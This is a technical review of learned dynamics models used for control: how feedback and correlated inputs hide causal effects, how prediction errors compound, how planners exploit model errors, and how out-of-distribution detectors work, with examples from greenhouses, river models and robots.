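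An ordinary on–off thermostat avoids the exact ambiguity of the proportional controller because its log contains both on and off commands at the same temperature. With a target of 22 °C and a margin of 1 °C, for example, the heater is on at 22 °C while the room warms up and off at 22 °C while it cools down. But the log still contains only the heating and cooling periods the thermostat normally produces, so an hour without heating may be as unfamiliar as before.

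Extra excitation moves the system away from where its operators want it. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trained neural models on recordings of a robot that a controller was steering to a fixed point. The random excitation signal had a standard deviation of 10 in one set of recordings and 50 in the other, and the stronger signal pushed the robot much further off its path. The method allows only models that the known controller would stabilize, which excludes some wrong models but does not replace missing data.

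Recordings made under feedback can be as informative as recordings made without it, and sometimes more so. Gustavsson and colleagues found this in simple systems when they compared experiments that allowed the output to vary by the same amount. Work on designing informative inputs builds on this result.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

Feedback makes an input depend on the state, but inputs can also vary together. Suppose the heater and the fan in a box always run at the same time. At a given temperature, the heater adds 3 °C per step and the fan removes 1 °C, so the log shows a rise of 2 °C. A model in which the heater adds 2 °C and the fan does nothing fits the log as well as the true model. So does a model in which the fan adds 2 °C and the heater does nothing. If the heater runs alone, the true model predicts a rise of 3 °C, while the other two predict 2 °C and 0 °C.

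Usually the link is not perfect, and the log contains some exceptions. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is larger than with uncorrelated inputs by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When two inputs have a correlation of 0.85, the variance of their estimated coefficients in a linear model is 3.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it is 50 times. More data can compensate for this if the linear model has the right form. A neural network can combine its inputs in more ways, and it may not learn to separate their effects if doing so reduces training error only slightly.

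### An LSTM that confused warmth with evaporation

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, tested how correlated inputs affect river models. They used 212 catchments around the Great Lakes, 141 of them for training, and asked how much river flow would fall if the air warmed by 4 °C while rainfall stayed the same.

Potential evapotranspiration (PET) is the amount of water that would leave the land as vapor if the supply were unlimited. It depends on temperature, sunshine, humidity and wind. On most days these change together, so temperature alone predicts PET well in historical data. But in a warmer climate, temperature may rise without a matching increase in sunshine.

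Wi and Steinschneider calculated PET with two formulas. The Hamon formula uses temperature and day length, while the Priestley–Taylor formula also uses the energy that reaches the ground. They adjusted the two to give similar averages in the historical climate. The correlation with daily temperature was 0.94 for Hamon and 0.83 for Priestley–Taylor. After 4 °C of warming, the Hamon values were about 16% higher than the Priestley–Taylor values. Earlier research had found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the effect of warming, so a realistic model should predict less water loss with Priestley–Taylor.

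The researchers trained every model once with each formula for potential evapotranspiration (PET). Three of the models were process models, which calculate flow from simplified equations for soil, snow and groundwater. The others were an ordinary LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and a new version of the mass-conserving LSTM that limits evaporation. For the warming test, the researchers added 4 °C to every historical temperature, recalculated PET and left all other weather inputs unchanged.

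Under warming, the process models predicted median losses of average river flow of 17% to 25% with Hamon potential evapotranspiration (PET), but only 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor PET. The ordinary LSTM predicted a 20% loss with Priestley–Taylor and nearly the same with Hamon. Although PET was one of its inputs, its response to warming came mainly from temperature, which was a good proxy for evaporative demand in the training data but not in the test.

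This did not show in the LSTM's accuracy on historical data. On rivers withheld from training, all three neural networks had a median efficiency above 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The process models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 with settings taken from nearby rivers. Fitting the process models directly to the test rivers made them slightly better than the networks, which had no flow data from those rivers.

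### A limit on evaporation

Part of the mass-conserving LSTM's memory, called the trash cell, removes water that never reaches the river. Nothing restricts how much water goes there. This network also responded little to the choice of formula for potential evapotranspiration (PET).

The new version sends any loss above PET back to the river. If h₁ to h_D−1 are the amounts that the other memory cells release and h_D is the amount in the trash cell, the predicted flow is

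y(t) = h₁(t) + … + h_D−1(t) + max(0, h_D(t) − PET(t))

For example, if the trash cell holds 5 mm of water on a day when PET is 3 mm, 2 mm returns to the river. After this change, the network lost considerably less water with Priestley–Taylor PET than with Hamon PET, and its losses were close to those of the process models. It still predicted historical river flow about as accurately as the other networks.

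The new network's agreement with the process models under warming is partly built in, because PET directly limits its losses. Estimates of actual evaporation, which combine satellite data with a model and were not used to train any of the networks, provide separate evidence. On these estimates, the mass-conserving LSTM had a median efficiency between 0.53 and 0.57. The version with the limit did about as well as the two best process models, which scored between 0.79 and 0.80. However, the estimates also rely on Priestley–Taylor PET, so they are not fully independent of the limit. The limit assumes that all missing water evaporates, which would be wrong where people pump water out of the catchment or where it drains into deep groundwater. Networks constrained to respond to heating with the right sign use physical knowledge in a similar way.

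### Warmer catchments in the training data did not solve the problem

The Great Lakes LSTM might have failed because it had never been trained on data from a warm enough place. Wi and Steinschneider therefore tested another LSTM, trained on 531 catchments across the United States, many of them much warmer. For 29 catchments around the Great Lakes, it predicted a median loss of about 25%, which was no improvement.

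The LSTM probably learned the combined effect of temperature and solar radiation, then applied it to temperature alone. Daily values of the two had a median correlation of 0.85 in the US catchments studied. When one of two catchments with similar rainfall was 4 °C warmer, its river carried about 20% less water on average and its potential evapotranspiration (PET) was about 20% higher, but it also received about 9% more solar energy. With the same warming and no extra solar energy, the Priestley–Taylor formula gives an increase in PET of only 9% to 14%.

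Range shift is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The national network was trained on data from places at the higher temperatures, but not from cool places that became warmer without becoming sunnier. The larger data set did help when the researchers also updated fixed descriptions of each catchment, such as its average temperature. The Great Lakes networks then predicted unrealistic increases in flow at 15% to 40% of locations, while the national network remained stable.

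No measurements of a future climate exist to test these predictions, so Wi and Steinschneider judge the networks against process models and the assumption that energy-based PET is more realistic. Earlier research supports that assumption, but the process models are not a reliable standard for every result, because they disagreed even on whether the lowest flows would rise or fall.

The test is also artificial, because real warming would change humidity, cloud and rainfall along with temperature. A network might do better with a realistic combination of inputs. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge this, and note that neural networks usually lose accuracy when the correlations among their inputs change. The test shows that the LSTM had not separated temperature from evaporative demand, but does not measure how wrong a forecast for a real future climate would be.

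### A robot arm under unfamiliar controllers

*A Real-Robot Dataset for Assessing Transferability of Learned Dynamics Models*, by Agudelo-España, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (ICRA robotics conference, 2020), tests changes of controller using data recorded from a robot arm with three joints. The models predicted the arm's motion from past measurements and the torques commanded at each joint, a thousand times a second.

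The controllers made the joints follow random mixtures of three sine waves, with frequencies of up to 3.75 Hz in slow recordings and between 3.75 and 7.5 Hz in fast ones. The arm moved either in the left part of its workspace or throughout the safe area. The researchers trained the models on 38 slow 14-second recordings from the left part, then tested them on new recordings of the same kind and on three unfamiliar kinds: fast motion on the left, slow motion throughout the safe area, and fast motion throughout the safe area.

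This layout resembles the two-by-two experiment proposed for the greenhouse, but it separates range and pattern less cleanly. Raising the frequency of the motion also produces higher speeds and larger torques, so it changes the range as well as the pattern.

Errors were always substantially higher under unfamiliar controllers, and the ranking of the models changed. Neural networks were the most accurate under the familiar controller, but a linear model that used the last ten measurements ranked first under the unfamiliar ones. In general, flexible models such as neural networks and Gaussian processes fell in the ranking, and simpler ones rose. Selecting a model by its error on familiar data would therefore have been a mistake if it was going to be used with a new controller.

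Part of the increase in error arose because the unfamiliar recordings were harder to predict, regardless of the training data. Agudelo-España and colleagues note that the arm moved more aggressively in them, which makes its motion harder to predict. Training on the fast recordings and testing on the slow ones would have shown how much of the difference came from difficulty alone, but they did not do this. The change in the models' ranking is better evidence of the effect of unfamiliar inputs, because every model was tested on the same recordings.

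Models based on rigid-body physics were perfect in a simulated version of the test but did very poorly on the real arm. The researchers suspect that the equations leave out some of the real arm's behavior, such as the nonlinear behavior of its motors.

### A simulated walker that stands, walks and runs

Lutter and colleagues changed the task rather than the controller settings. They trained models of a simulated two-legged walker on data from one task and used them to plan movements for another. Each model was an ensemble of five neural networks. The deterministic version predicted a single next state, while the stochastic version predicted a mean and a spread. The score is the average reward, with a maximum of 1,000.

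| Training task | Model | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Deterministic | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Standing | Stochastic | 690 | 426 | 141 |
| Walking | Deterministic | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Walking | Stochastic | 783 | 750 | 301 |
| Running | Deterministic | 865 | 840 | 465 |
| Running | Stochastic | 669 | 328 | 158 |
| None | The simulator itself | 968 | 921 | 590 |

The deterministic models transferred well in most cases. The clearest exception was the model trained on standing, which scored 395 on running, compared with 465 for the model trained on running. The walker's running data include upright postures, but its standing data contain little fast motion.

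The models trained on walking scored highest on all three tasks in both versions, including running, where they beat the models trained on running. The ranges of results overlap for the deterministic models, so their lead may be chance, but the results don't support the idea that data from the target task are always best.

These tests were easier than the task names suggest. The data came from five stages of a controller's training, from random to skilled movement, so even the standing data included varied motion. The planner also received the true state and replanned 100 times a second, so it could correct many errors before they grew. A high reward therefore doesn't mean that the model could predict a long run accurately.

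The stochastic models did worse than the deterministic ones in every cell of the table, including those where the task stayed the same. But the deterministic models trained on predictions several steps ahead, while the stochastic ones trained on single steps, so the gap may not come from predicting a spread.

### Tests and evidence from 2026

Researchers have recently studied the same question in world models, which are learned dynamics models that often predict camera images. Roboticists commonly train these models on demonstrations by skilled people. *PlayWorld* (2026) points out that a skilled operator seldom drops or misses an object, so the data contain few examples of what happens after such mistakes. When a new controller makes one, the model may still predict the kind of result an expert would have produced. As with feedback in the heated box, the operator's choice of action depends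 on the situation, so the data contain few other actions in the same situation.

*AnyGoal* (2026) isolates this problem more carefully than the robot-arm test. Its test cases use only states, actions and physical rules that occur in the training data, but combine states and actions in ways that the training behavior seldom or never produced. This is close to a pure input-pattern shift, so a model's errors on these tests can't be due to unfamiliar temperatures, speeds or objects.

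A model needs more varied training data the further its use will depart from the recorded behavior. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, warns that a model trained on data from a single controller can give plausible but wrong predictions elsewhere. Its method therefore collects data from several different behaviors. These do not need to cover every possible movement, because the method changes the controller only in small steps, and data far from the controller's present behavior would add little. The same argument could apply to a greenhouse controller that makes small adjustments to a familiar schedule, but a controller that is free to leave the heater off for an hour would need a model trained on a log that includes pauses of that length.

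## How errors grow over a long prediction and how a controller finds them

A greenhouse controller that plans an hour ahead in one-minute steps needs a free-running prediction of 60 steps. Small errors can grow large over those steps, and how much they grow depends heavily on the system. The controller makes this worse by comparing many input sequences and picking the one with the best predicted outcome, which may look best only because the prediction is wrong.

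### A recursion for the error

Suppose a model of the heated box has the right equation but predicts d = 0.05 °C too much at every step. If x̂ is the predicted temperature, the box and the model follow

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

x̂(t+1) = a x̂(t) + u(t) + d

Subtracting the first line from the second gives a rule for the error e(t) = x̂(t) − x(t). The control input cancels out.

e(t+1) = a e(t) + d

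A free-running prediction starts from a measured temperature, so e(0) = 0. After t steps the error is d(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹). For a between 0 and 1, the error approaches d/(1 − a) as t grows.

| a | After 10 steps (°C) | After 60 steps (°C) | After 100 steps (°C) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Settles at 0.5 °C |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 2.26 | 3.17 | Settles at 5 °C |
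| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 | Grows by 0.05 °C per step |
| 1.05 | 0.63 | 17.7 | 130 | Grows exponentially |

At each step, a box with a = 0.9 loses a tenth of its deviation, and the prediction loses a tenth of its accumulated error. For a well-insulated box with a = 0.99, both losses are only a hundredth. Values above 1 describe unstable systems, such as a pole balanced upright, which falls faster the further it leans. The four errors are still similar after ten steps, so a ten-step test would reveal little about how much they differ after 60.

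Errors that vary randomly in sign partly cancel. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, the standard deviation of the accumulated error settles at 0.05/√(1 − a²), which is 0.11 °C for a = 0.9 and 0.35 °C for a = 0.99. In the slower box (a = 0.99), a constant error of 0.05 °C would instead grow to 5 °C.

A model can also have the wrong coefficient, â instead of a. The recursion is then

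e(t+1) = â e(t) + (â − a) x(t)

With â = 0.8, a = 0.9 and a start at x = 10, this gives the errors of the first free-running example. Each step now multiplies the existing error by the model's own coefficient, so a model that has learned 1.01 for a stable box will diverge even though the box does not.

### How the error moves the model away from its data

The table assumes that d stays constant, but in a free-running prediction the model's inputs contain its earlier errors. The greenhouse LSTM takes ten past temperatures as input, so after ten steps all of them are predictions. If they drift to values or combinations missing from the training data, the one-step error grows as well. This range shift can happen even while the real temperature stays within the training range.

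Suppose the one-step error is 0.05 °C plus k times the error accumulated so far. The recursion becomes

e(t+1) = (a + k) e(t) + 0.05

For a = 0.9 and k = 0.05, the error settles at 1 °C instead of 0.5 °C. At k = 0.09 it settles at 5 °C, and at k = 0.1 or above it never settles, even though the box itself is stable. In practice the model's form may stop the growth, since an LSTM's predictions are bounded, although a polynomial's are not.

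### Which systems compound errors

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tested neural networks on simulated linear systems with three state variables. They chose each system's poles, which play the role of a in the recursion. When the poles were well below 1, the error soon leveled off. Accuracy fell quickly as the poles approached 1, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot.

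Other factors had less effect on how fast the error grew. Extra noise raised the error but did not make it compound faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 did not speed up the compounding either, as long as the dynamics stayed comparable. Changing the network's size or the amount of training data made little difference.

An error that levels off can still be too large. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the error leveled off only when the predictions were already useless for control. A linear model did about as well as the networks on these systems, and so did a baseline that always predicts zero.

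The tie with the zero model occurred partly because the researchers drew the effect of the control input at random for every run, so no model could learn it. When they removed that effect, the error fell by a factor of about 100, though its growth over time looked similar. The experiment is therefore better evidence about stability than about the choice of model. On three simulated robots, the ranking of the models changed from one robot to the next.

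### Training on measurements or on the model's own outputs

In series-parallel training, a network always receives measured past outputs, as in one-step prediction. In parallel training, it receives its own earlier predictions, as in free-running prediction.

Suppose a slow box has a true coefficient of 0.99 and the model uses 0.98. At x = 5, the model's one-step error is only 0.05 °C, which sensor noise could hide. But if the heater stays at u = 0.05, the real box settles at 0.05/0.01 = 5 °C above rest, while the model settles at 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 °C. Parallel training over a long enough stretch penalizes this 2.5 °C error, whereas series-parallel training penalizes only the 0.05 °C error.

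Strasser and colleagues compared the two modes using five types of network on two real systems, a pneumatic valve and an industrial robot. For the valve, the networks predicted the chamber pressure and the position of a plunger from two control voltages. They trained on 900 recordings of 500 steps each and had to predict 3,500 steps in the test. For the robot, the networks predicted the positions of six joints from the motor torques. They trained on about 67 minutes of movement and were tested on six.

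The table gives the normalized RMSE, which divides each output's error by that output's standard deviation and combines the results. A model that always predicted each output's average would score 1.41 on the valve and 2.45 on the robot.

| Network | Valve, series-parallel | Valve, parallel | Robot, series-parallel | Robot, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.94 | 0.69 |
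| Simple recurrent network | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.51 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.95 | 0.68 |
| Gated recurrent unit | 1.53 | 0.28 | 1.76 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional network | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.36 | 0.72 |

Training networks on their own past outputs, called parallel training, gave better results than training them on measured outputs in all ten comparisons. On the robot, a linear model scored 0.82, which was better than every network trained on measured outputs but worse than every network trained in parallel. On the valve, the gated recurrent unit was worse than a constant guess when trained on measured outputs and second best when trained in parallel.

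Parallel training is slower than series-parallel training because it must compute predictions one after another, while series-parallel training can process many steps at once. Parallel training also cannot make up for missing data. The best valve network still made brief errors where the valve moved between open and closed, because the training data contained few examples of the contact forces involved.

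A compromise is to train on short free-running stretches. Rao, Saviolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Long-Horizon Predictions for Quadrotor Dynamics*, tested models of a small four-rotor aircraft over 60 steps, or 0.6 seconds. For an LSTM that used the last five readings, training on ten-step instead of one-step predictions reduced the mean squared velocity error from 0.326 to 0.207. Keeping one-step training but extending the history to 20 readings reduced it more, to 0.155, and both changes together reduced it to 0.089.

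*Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts the state at a future time directly, without recursion. Its inputs are the starting state, the future time and the settings of a controller. The model was clearly more accurate than one-step models when predicting more than about 50 steps ahead. But because it takes the controller's settings instead of individual commands, a planner cannot use it to compare arbitrary input sequences.

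### Why planning favors wrong predictions

Suppose a controller uses the earlier model of a heated box, which treats the walls as permanently warm because its training log contained only short pauses in heating. The controller must keep the box at least 5 °C warmer than the room for an hour, using as little energy as possible. It compares two plans (the 50 Wh figure is invented).

| Plan | Energy | Lowest predicted excess (°C) | Lowest real excess (°C) |
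|---|---|---|---|
| Heat with ten-minute pauses, as in the log | 50 Wh | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Leave the heater off for the whole hour | 0 Wh | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The model predicts that both plans meet the requirement, and the second uses no energy, so the controller leaves the heater off. The temperature in the real box drops below the limit after about 13 minutes. A randomly chosen schedule would rarely include an hour without heating, but a search for the plan that uses the least energy selects one that does.

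Searching also selects for random errors. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and the model's cost predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will average about 8.5 among 10 plans, 7.5 among 100 and 6.8 among 1,000. Searching more plans lowers the predicted cost of the chosen plan, but its true cost is still 10.

Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) warned in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* that a planner may find actions whose predicted rewards are high only because the model is invalid for those actions.

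### Longer searches and worse plans in world models

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in world models that predict a compressed version of camera images. They compared two planners on a maze task. A gradient-based planner repeatedly adjusts one input sequence in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws many random sequences, keeps the best and draws the next batch around them. The gap between real and predicted distance grew as the gradient-based planner ran, but there was practically no gap with CEM. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that CEM appears more robust to model error.

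That conclusion does not hold for every task. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM on released world models and tested its current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task called Wall, the planner had to steer through a door between two rooms. Its plans solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved.

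Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. One of those six used CEM on a maze task with the same type of world model that Agrawal and colleagues used, and its final plans solved all 50 of the problems solved earlier in the search. The maze results in the two papers therefore agree, and the apparent robustness of CEM seems to depend on the task.

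These failure rates come from plans carried out from start to finish. Model predictive control replans after every few steps, which corrects some mistakes. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the success rate was 64% without replanning and 70% with it.

Stopping the search early would help only if someone knew when to stop, which the predicted cost doesn't show. Agrawal and colleagues instead altered the model's training inputs slightly, in the direction that most increased its error, and trained it to predict the original outcome. With this model, the gradient-based planner matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories, with outcomes from a simulator, did not improve it.

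### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A planner can also take the model's uncertainty into account. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced a widely used version of this idea for learning a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, from a fixed log. The policy trains inside the learned model and receives

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

A group of networks estimates the uncertainty, and the penalty subtracted from the predicted reward is λ times that estimate. With λ = 1, an unfamiliar action with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 6. A familiar action with a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 7, so the policy chooses it.

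Yu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the total penalized reward is a lower bound on the real reward. Let J(π) be the real reward of a policy π and ε(π) the uncertainty it accumulates in the model. The learned policy π* then satisfies

J(π*) ≥ J(π) − 2λ ε(π) for every policy π

The policy can go outside the range of the training data where the gain is worth the risk. But the proof assumes a reliable error bound, which the networks' estimate does not provide. If every network had learned from the log that the walls stay warm, all of them could give low error estimates for the hour without heating, and the penalty would do little. The river networks had the same weakness, since their flood predictions were close to one another but badly wrong.

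MOPO, which adds the penalty to an earlier method called MBPO, did better than MBPO in 11 of 12 tests on simulated walking and running robots. With the penalty, the policy could still depart from the data in useful ways. Trained on recordings of a simulated animal running, it learned to jump while running and scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded run.

The exception shows that caution can reduce performance. On a one-legged hopping robot, with a log that was half expert behavior, MOPO scored 23.7 and MBPO 56.0, though MBPO's results varied widely. Copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance when the data contain it. Even so, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning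 Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to learned models of real robots.

### Limiting the controller to familiar inputs

A simpler safeguard is to forbid control values that are rare in the log. Hinderyckx and Guillaume (2024), in *Linearised Data-Driven LSTM-Based Control of Multi-Input HVAC Systems*, did this for heating and ventilation in simulated buildings. They trained an LSTM on nine months of data from a rule-based controller. A new controller then used the LSTM to plan, but could choose only values between two percentiles of the recorded ones, by default excluding the lowest and highest 0.1%.

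In a two-zone office, this limit was too loose for one zone. The table compares the LSTM's RMSE on data from the old controller with its RMSE during a week under the new one.

| Zone | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.24 °C | 0.27 °C |
| South | 0.14 °C | 1.14 °C |

Hinderyckx and Guillaume attribute the south zone's error to heating settings that differed greatly from those in the training data. Excluding the lowest and highest 5% of settings instead made the predictions more accurate and the control better. But a tighter limit may also rule out settings that the building needs on an unusually cold day.

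Despite the error of 1.14 °C, the new controller reduced discomfort in the south zone by 64% and cost by 3% compared with the rule-based controller. This is probably partly because it measured the temperature and planned again at every step. It also returned control to the rule-based controller whenever the comfort limits were constant, which kept the building close to its recorded behavior much of the time.

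Percentile limits apply to individual values, so they prevent range shift in the inputs but not input-pattern shift. In a single-zone building, a version of the controller that never returned control switched the heating on and off more often than the old rules had. The LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.26 to 0.45 °C.

Tian and colleagues found the same weakness when they restricted every input to the range of the training data. On Wall, the share of solved problems that CEM later lost fell from 52% to 37%. On the cube task it stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the inputs had been out of range. The planner was combining in-range values into sequences the model mispredicted. The limit also lowered overall success from 64% to 61% on the cube task and from 77% to 70% on a third task.

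Restricting whole input sequences addresses this problem more directly. Mishra and colleagues trained a second network to generate ten-step input sequences like those in the log, and the planner searched only the sequences this network could produce. If the log contained only short pauses in heating, such a planner would be unlikely to propose an hour without heating, even when that was the right plan.

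Tian and colleagues instead check each plan against its own prediction. Their world models predict one state for every five inputs, and a small extra network estimates the sum of those five inputs from the predicted states before and after them. If the estimate differs from the planned sum, the plan receives a penalty. In the heated box, a plan that applies no heat but predicts constant warmth would fail this check if the extra network had learned that constant warmth requires heat.

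This check raised CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. The original success rate was low partly because some recorded positions in the training data disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected positions reached 82% without the check.

### Keeping the whole path near the data

A control input that is common in the training data for the current state can still lead to a state outside that data. For example, switching on a greenhouse heater at 29 °C may be common in the log. But if the heater stays hot and keeps warming the air after it switches off, the temperature may pass the highest recorded value whatever the controller does next.

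Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, designed a limit that takes the future into account. Let P(x, u) be the density of the training data around a state x and an input u, which is high where the log has many similar examples. The method gives each pair the value

G(x(0), u(0)) = min over future inputs of max over t of [−log P(x(t), u(t))]

The maximum is the value at the least familiar moment on a path, and the minimum is taken over future inputs to make that moment as familiar as possible. If G is low, some path stays near the data indefinitely.

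Suppose the controller requires a density of at least 0.1 and has two possible inputs.

| Input | Density now | Lowest density on the best path afterward | Limit on present density | Lyapunov density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | Allowed | Allowed |

A controller that checks only the present density may choose A and then have no familiar input left. Checking the density over a longer plan does not remove the problem. Kang and colleagues showed that for any planning horizon, there is a case in which the controller runs out of familiar inputs just after the plan ends.

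How far the system can move under this limit depends on the log. Kang and colleagues calculated G for a system that spirals away from its resting point unless a controller intervenes. With a log of random inputs, the system could stay at high density only in a very small region, whereas a log from a noisy stabilizing controller let it stay in most of the densely covered region. The controller's feedback provided examples of how to remain near the data, although feedback can also hide the effect of an input.

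The researchers tested the method in simulation on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of blood glucose. In each task, limits based on the Lyapunov density model earned more reward than limits based on present density or on disagreement between networks. Planning without a limit rarely succeeded. The guarantee requires a correct G, but in practice a neural network has to learn G from the same log. Staying near the data also doesn't ensure that the dynamics model is accurate there.

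The required density has to suit the task. When it was low, the hopping robot fell over because the planner relied on wrong predictions. At a medium density, it reached its goal. At a high density, it stood still, which kept it close to the data but left the task undone.

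## Detecting that a model is being used outside its training data

A controller can avoid unfamiliar conditions or switch to a simpler backup only if a detector warns that the model no longer fits the situation. Before an action, the detector can use the measurements so far, the planned commands and the model's predictions. After the action, it can also compare the prediction with what happened, but by then a heater may have been off for an hour or a robot may have already moved.

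### Range checks and windows of past inputs

The simplest detector stores the minimum and maximum of each variable in the training log and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. It needs almost no computation, and it can check planned commands and predicted temperatures before the controller acts. However, it misses new combinations and new sequences of values that are each within range.

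Suppose a log covers box temperatures from 20 to 30 °C, in cool and warm rooms, while the heater alternates between ten minutes on and ten minutes off. A planner proposes an hour without heating, during which the box would cool from 28 to 22 °C. Every temperature and heater setting in the plan passes the range check. Each pair of temperature and heater setting would pass too, because in a cool room the heater was often off at 22 °C. Only the sequence of heater commands is new, so the detector has to compare a window of past commands with the windows in the log.

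| Minutes since switch-off | Last 10 commands | Last 15 commands |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | In the log | In the log |
| 12 | In the log | 2 commands differ from the closest match |
| 15 or more | In the log | 5 commands differ from the closest match |

Ten minutes after the controller switches the heater off, a window of ten commands contains only zeros, and it stays that way for the rest of the hour. The log has the same ten zeros at the end of every pause, so a detector using this window cannot distinguish the hour-long shutdown from a familiar pause. The window must be longer than the longest pause in the log. The greenhouse LSTM took in ten steps, so a detector that checked only that model's command inputs would have this problem. The controller can check the planned commands with a longer window and detect the unfamiliar sequence before it switches the heater off.

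Longer windows of commands need more data. A log of fixed length contains fewer close matches for thirty commands than for ten, so false alarms become more common. A few summary values, such as the minutes since the heater last ran and its average power over the past hour, can provide much of the same information as a longer window.

### Distance and density

A nearest-neighbor detector measures how far a new point lies from the closest examples in the training data. The point can be a single state and command or a whole window of them. The engineer has to choose how to scale each variable, because the distance depends on whether a difference of 1 °C counts as much as a difference of 10% or 100% of the heater's full power.

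Stoffel, Henkel and colleagues (2023) built this kind of detector into model predictive control of a simulated building energy system. When the detector found that the neural networks were extrapolating, a robust fallback controller took over. The networks and the detector kept retraining on new data, which widened the region where the networks could be used. They used two initial data sets, one with extensive excitation and one from operation at a fixed temperature target. Networks trained on the second tended to extrapolate at other operating points, and in that case the method improved control significantly. The improvement came from the detector, the fallback controller and the retraining together, so it doesn't show how reliably the detector identified bad predictions.

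Other methods draw a boundary around the data. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) used eight data sets to compare the convex hull with a one-class support vector machine, which encloses the regions where data are dense. Unlike the hull, the support vector machine excluded holes in the data and the empty space between clusters, but it also excluded regions with only a few data points. In a building log, these sparse regions could include the coldest days of the year, when heating matters most.

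An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest, with unusual points needing fewer. Zhu and Burer cite a comparison of six methods in which an isolation forest was generally the most accurate. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a flexible autoencoder sometimes reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well.

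All these detectors work before the system acts, but they measure how similar an input is to the training data, which doesn't determine how accurate the prediction is. A linear model of a linear system may be accurate far from its training data. If a fan wears out after training, the model can be wrong even on familiar inputs.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process calculates a variance along with each prediction. With one noise-free training example at distance d, it is

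variance = s² (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

Here ℓ is the length scale and s is the standard deviation far from all data. With s = 2 °C, the standard deviation is 0 at the training example, 1.6 °C one length scale away and almost 2 °C two length scales away. Adding more examples can only reduce the standard deviation.

The measured output affects the variance only through s and ℓ, which training usually fits to the data. The variance is therefore another measure of distance, with the advantages that the data help set its scales and that it is in degrees.

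A Gaussian process length scale fitted to smooth data can be too long outside the range of that data. For example, a safety switch may turn a heater off at 35 °C when the training log stops at 30 °C. If the log varies smoothly and training gives ℓ = 20 °C, the model's standard deviation at 36 °C is at most 0.6 °C, yet the model predicts that the heater is still heating when it is actually off.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

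An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same log from different random starting values, or on different samples of it. The models' predictions should be similar where the log has many examples and spread out where it has few. Planners can compute this spread before taking an action, so they can subtract it from the predicted reward. The spread can be far too small, as it was for the ten river networks in western Canada. Two studies from 2026 tested when it reliably detects that a model is being used outside its training data.

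Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, trained five networks to predict image features of a simulated running robot. When a controller trained for the task chose the actions, the robot stayed near the training data, and disagreement among the networks had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the later prediction error. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) With random actions, the correlation was 0.027. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situations and the future actions separately, and disagreement became less informative as either moved away from the training data. Disagreement may therefore be less reliable under both range shift and input-pattern shift, when a warning is most needed.

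Adding a distance measure to disagreement did not reliably improve the ranking of errors. Vakalis's equal mix of the two ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone on the networks used to develop it, but slightly worse when applied unchanged to two other types of world model.

| World model | Disagreement | Distance | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

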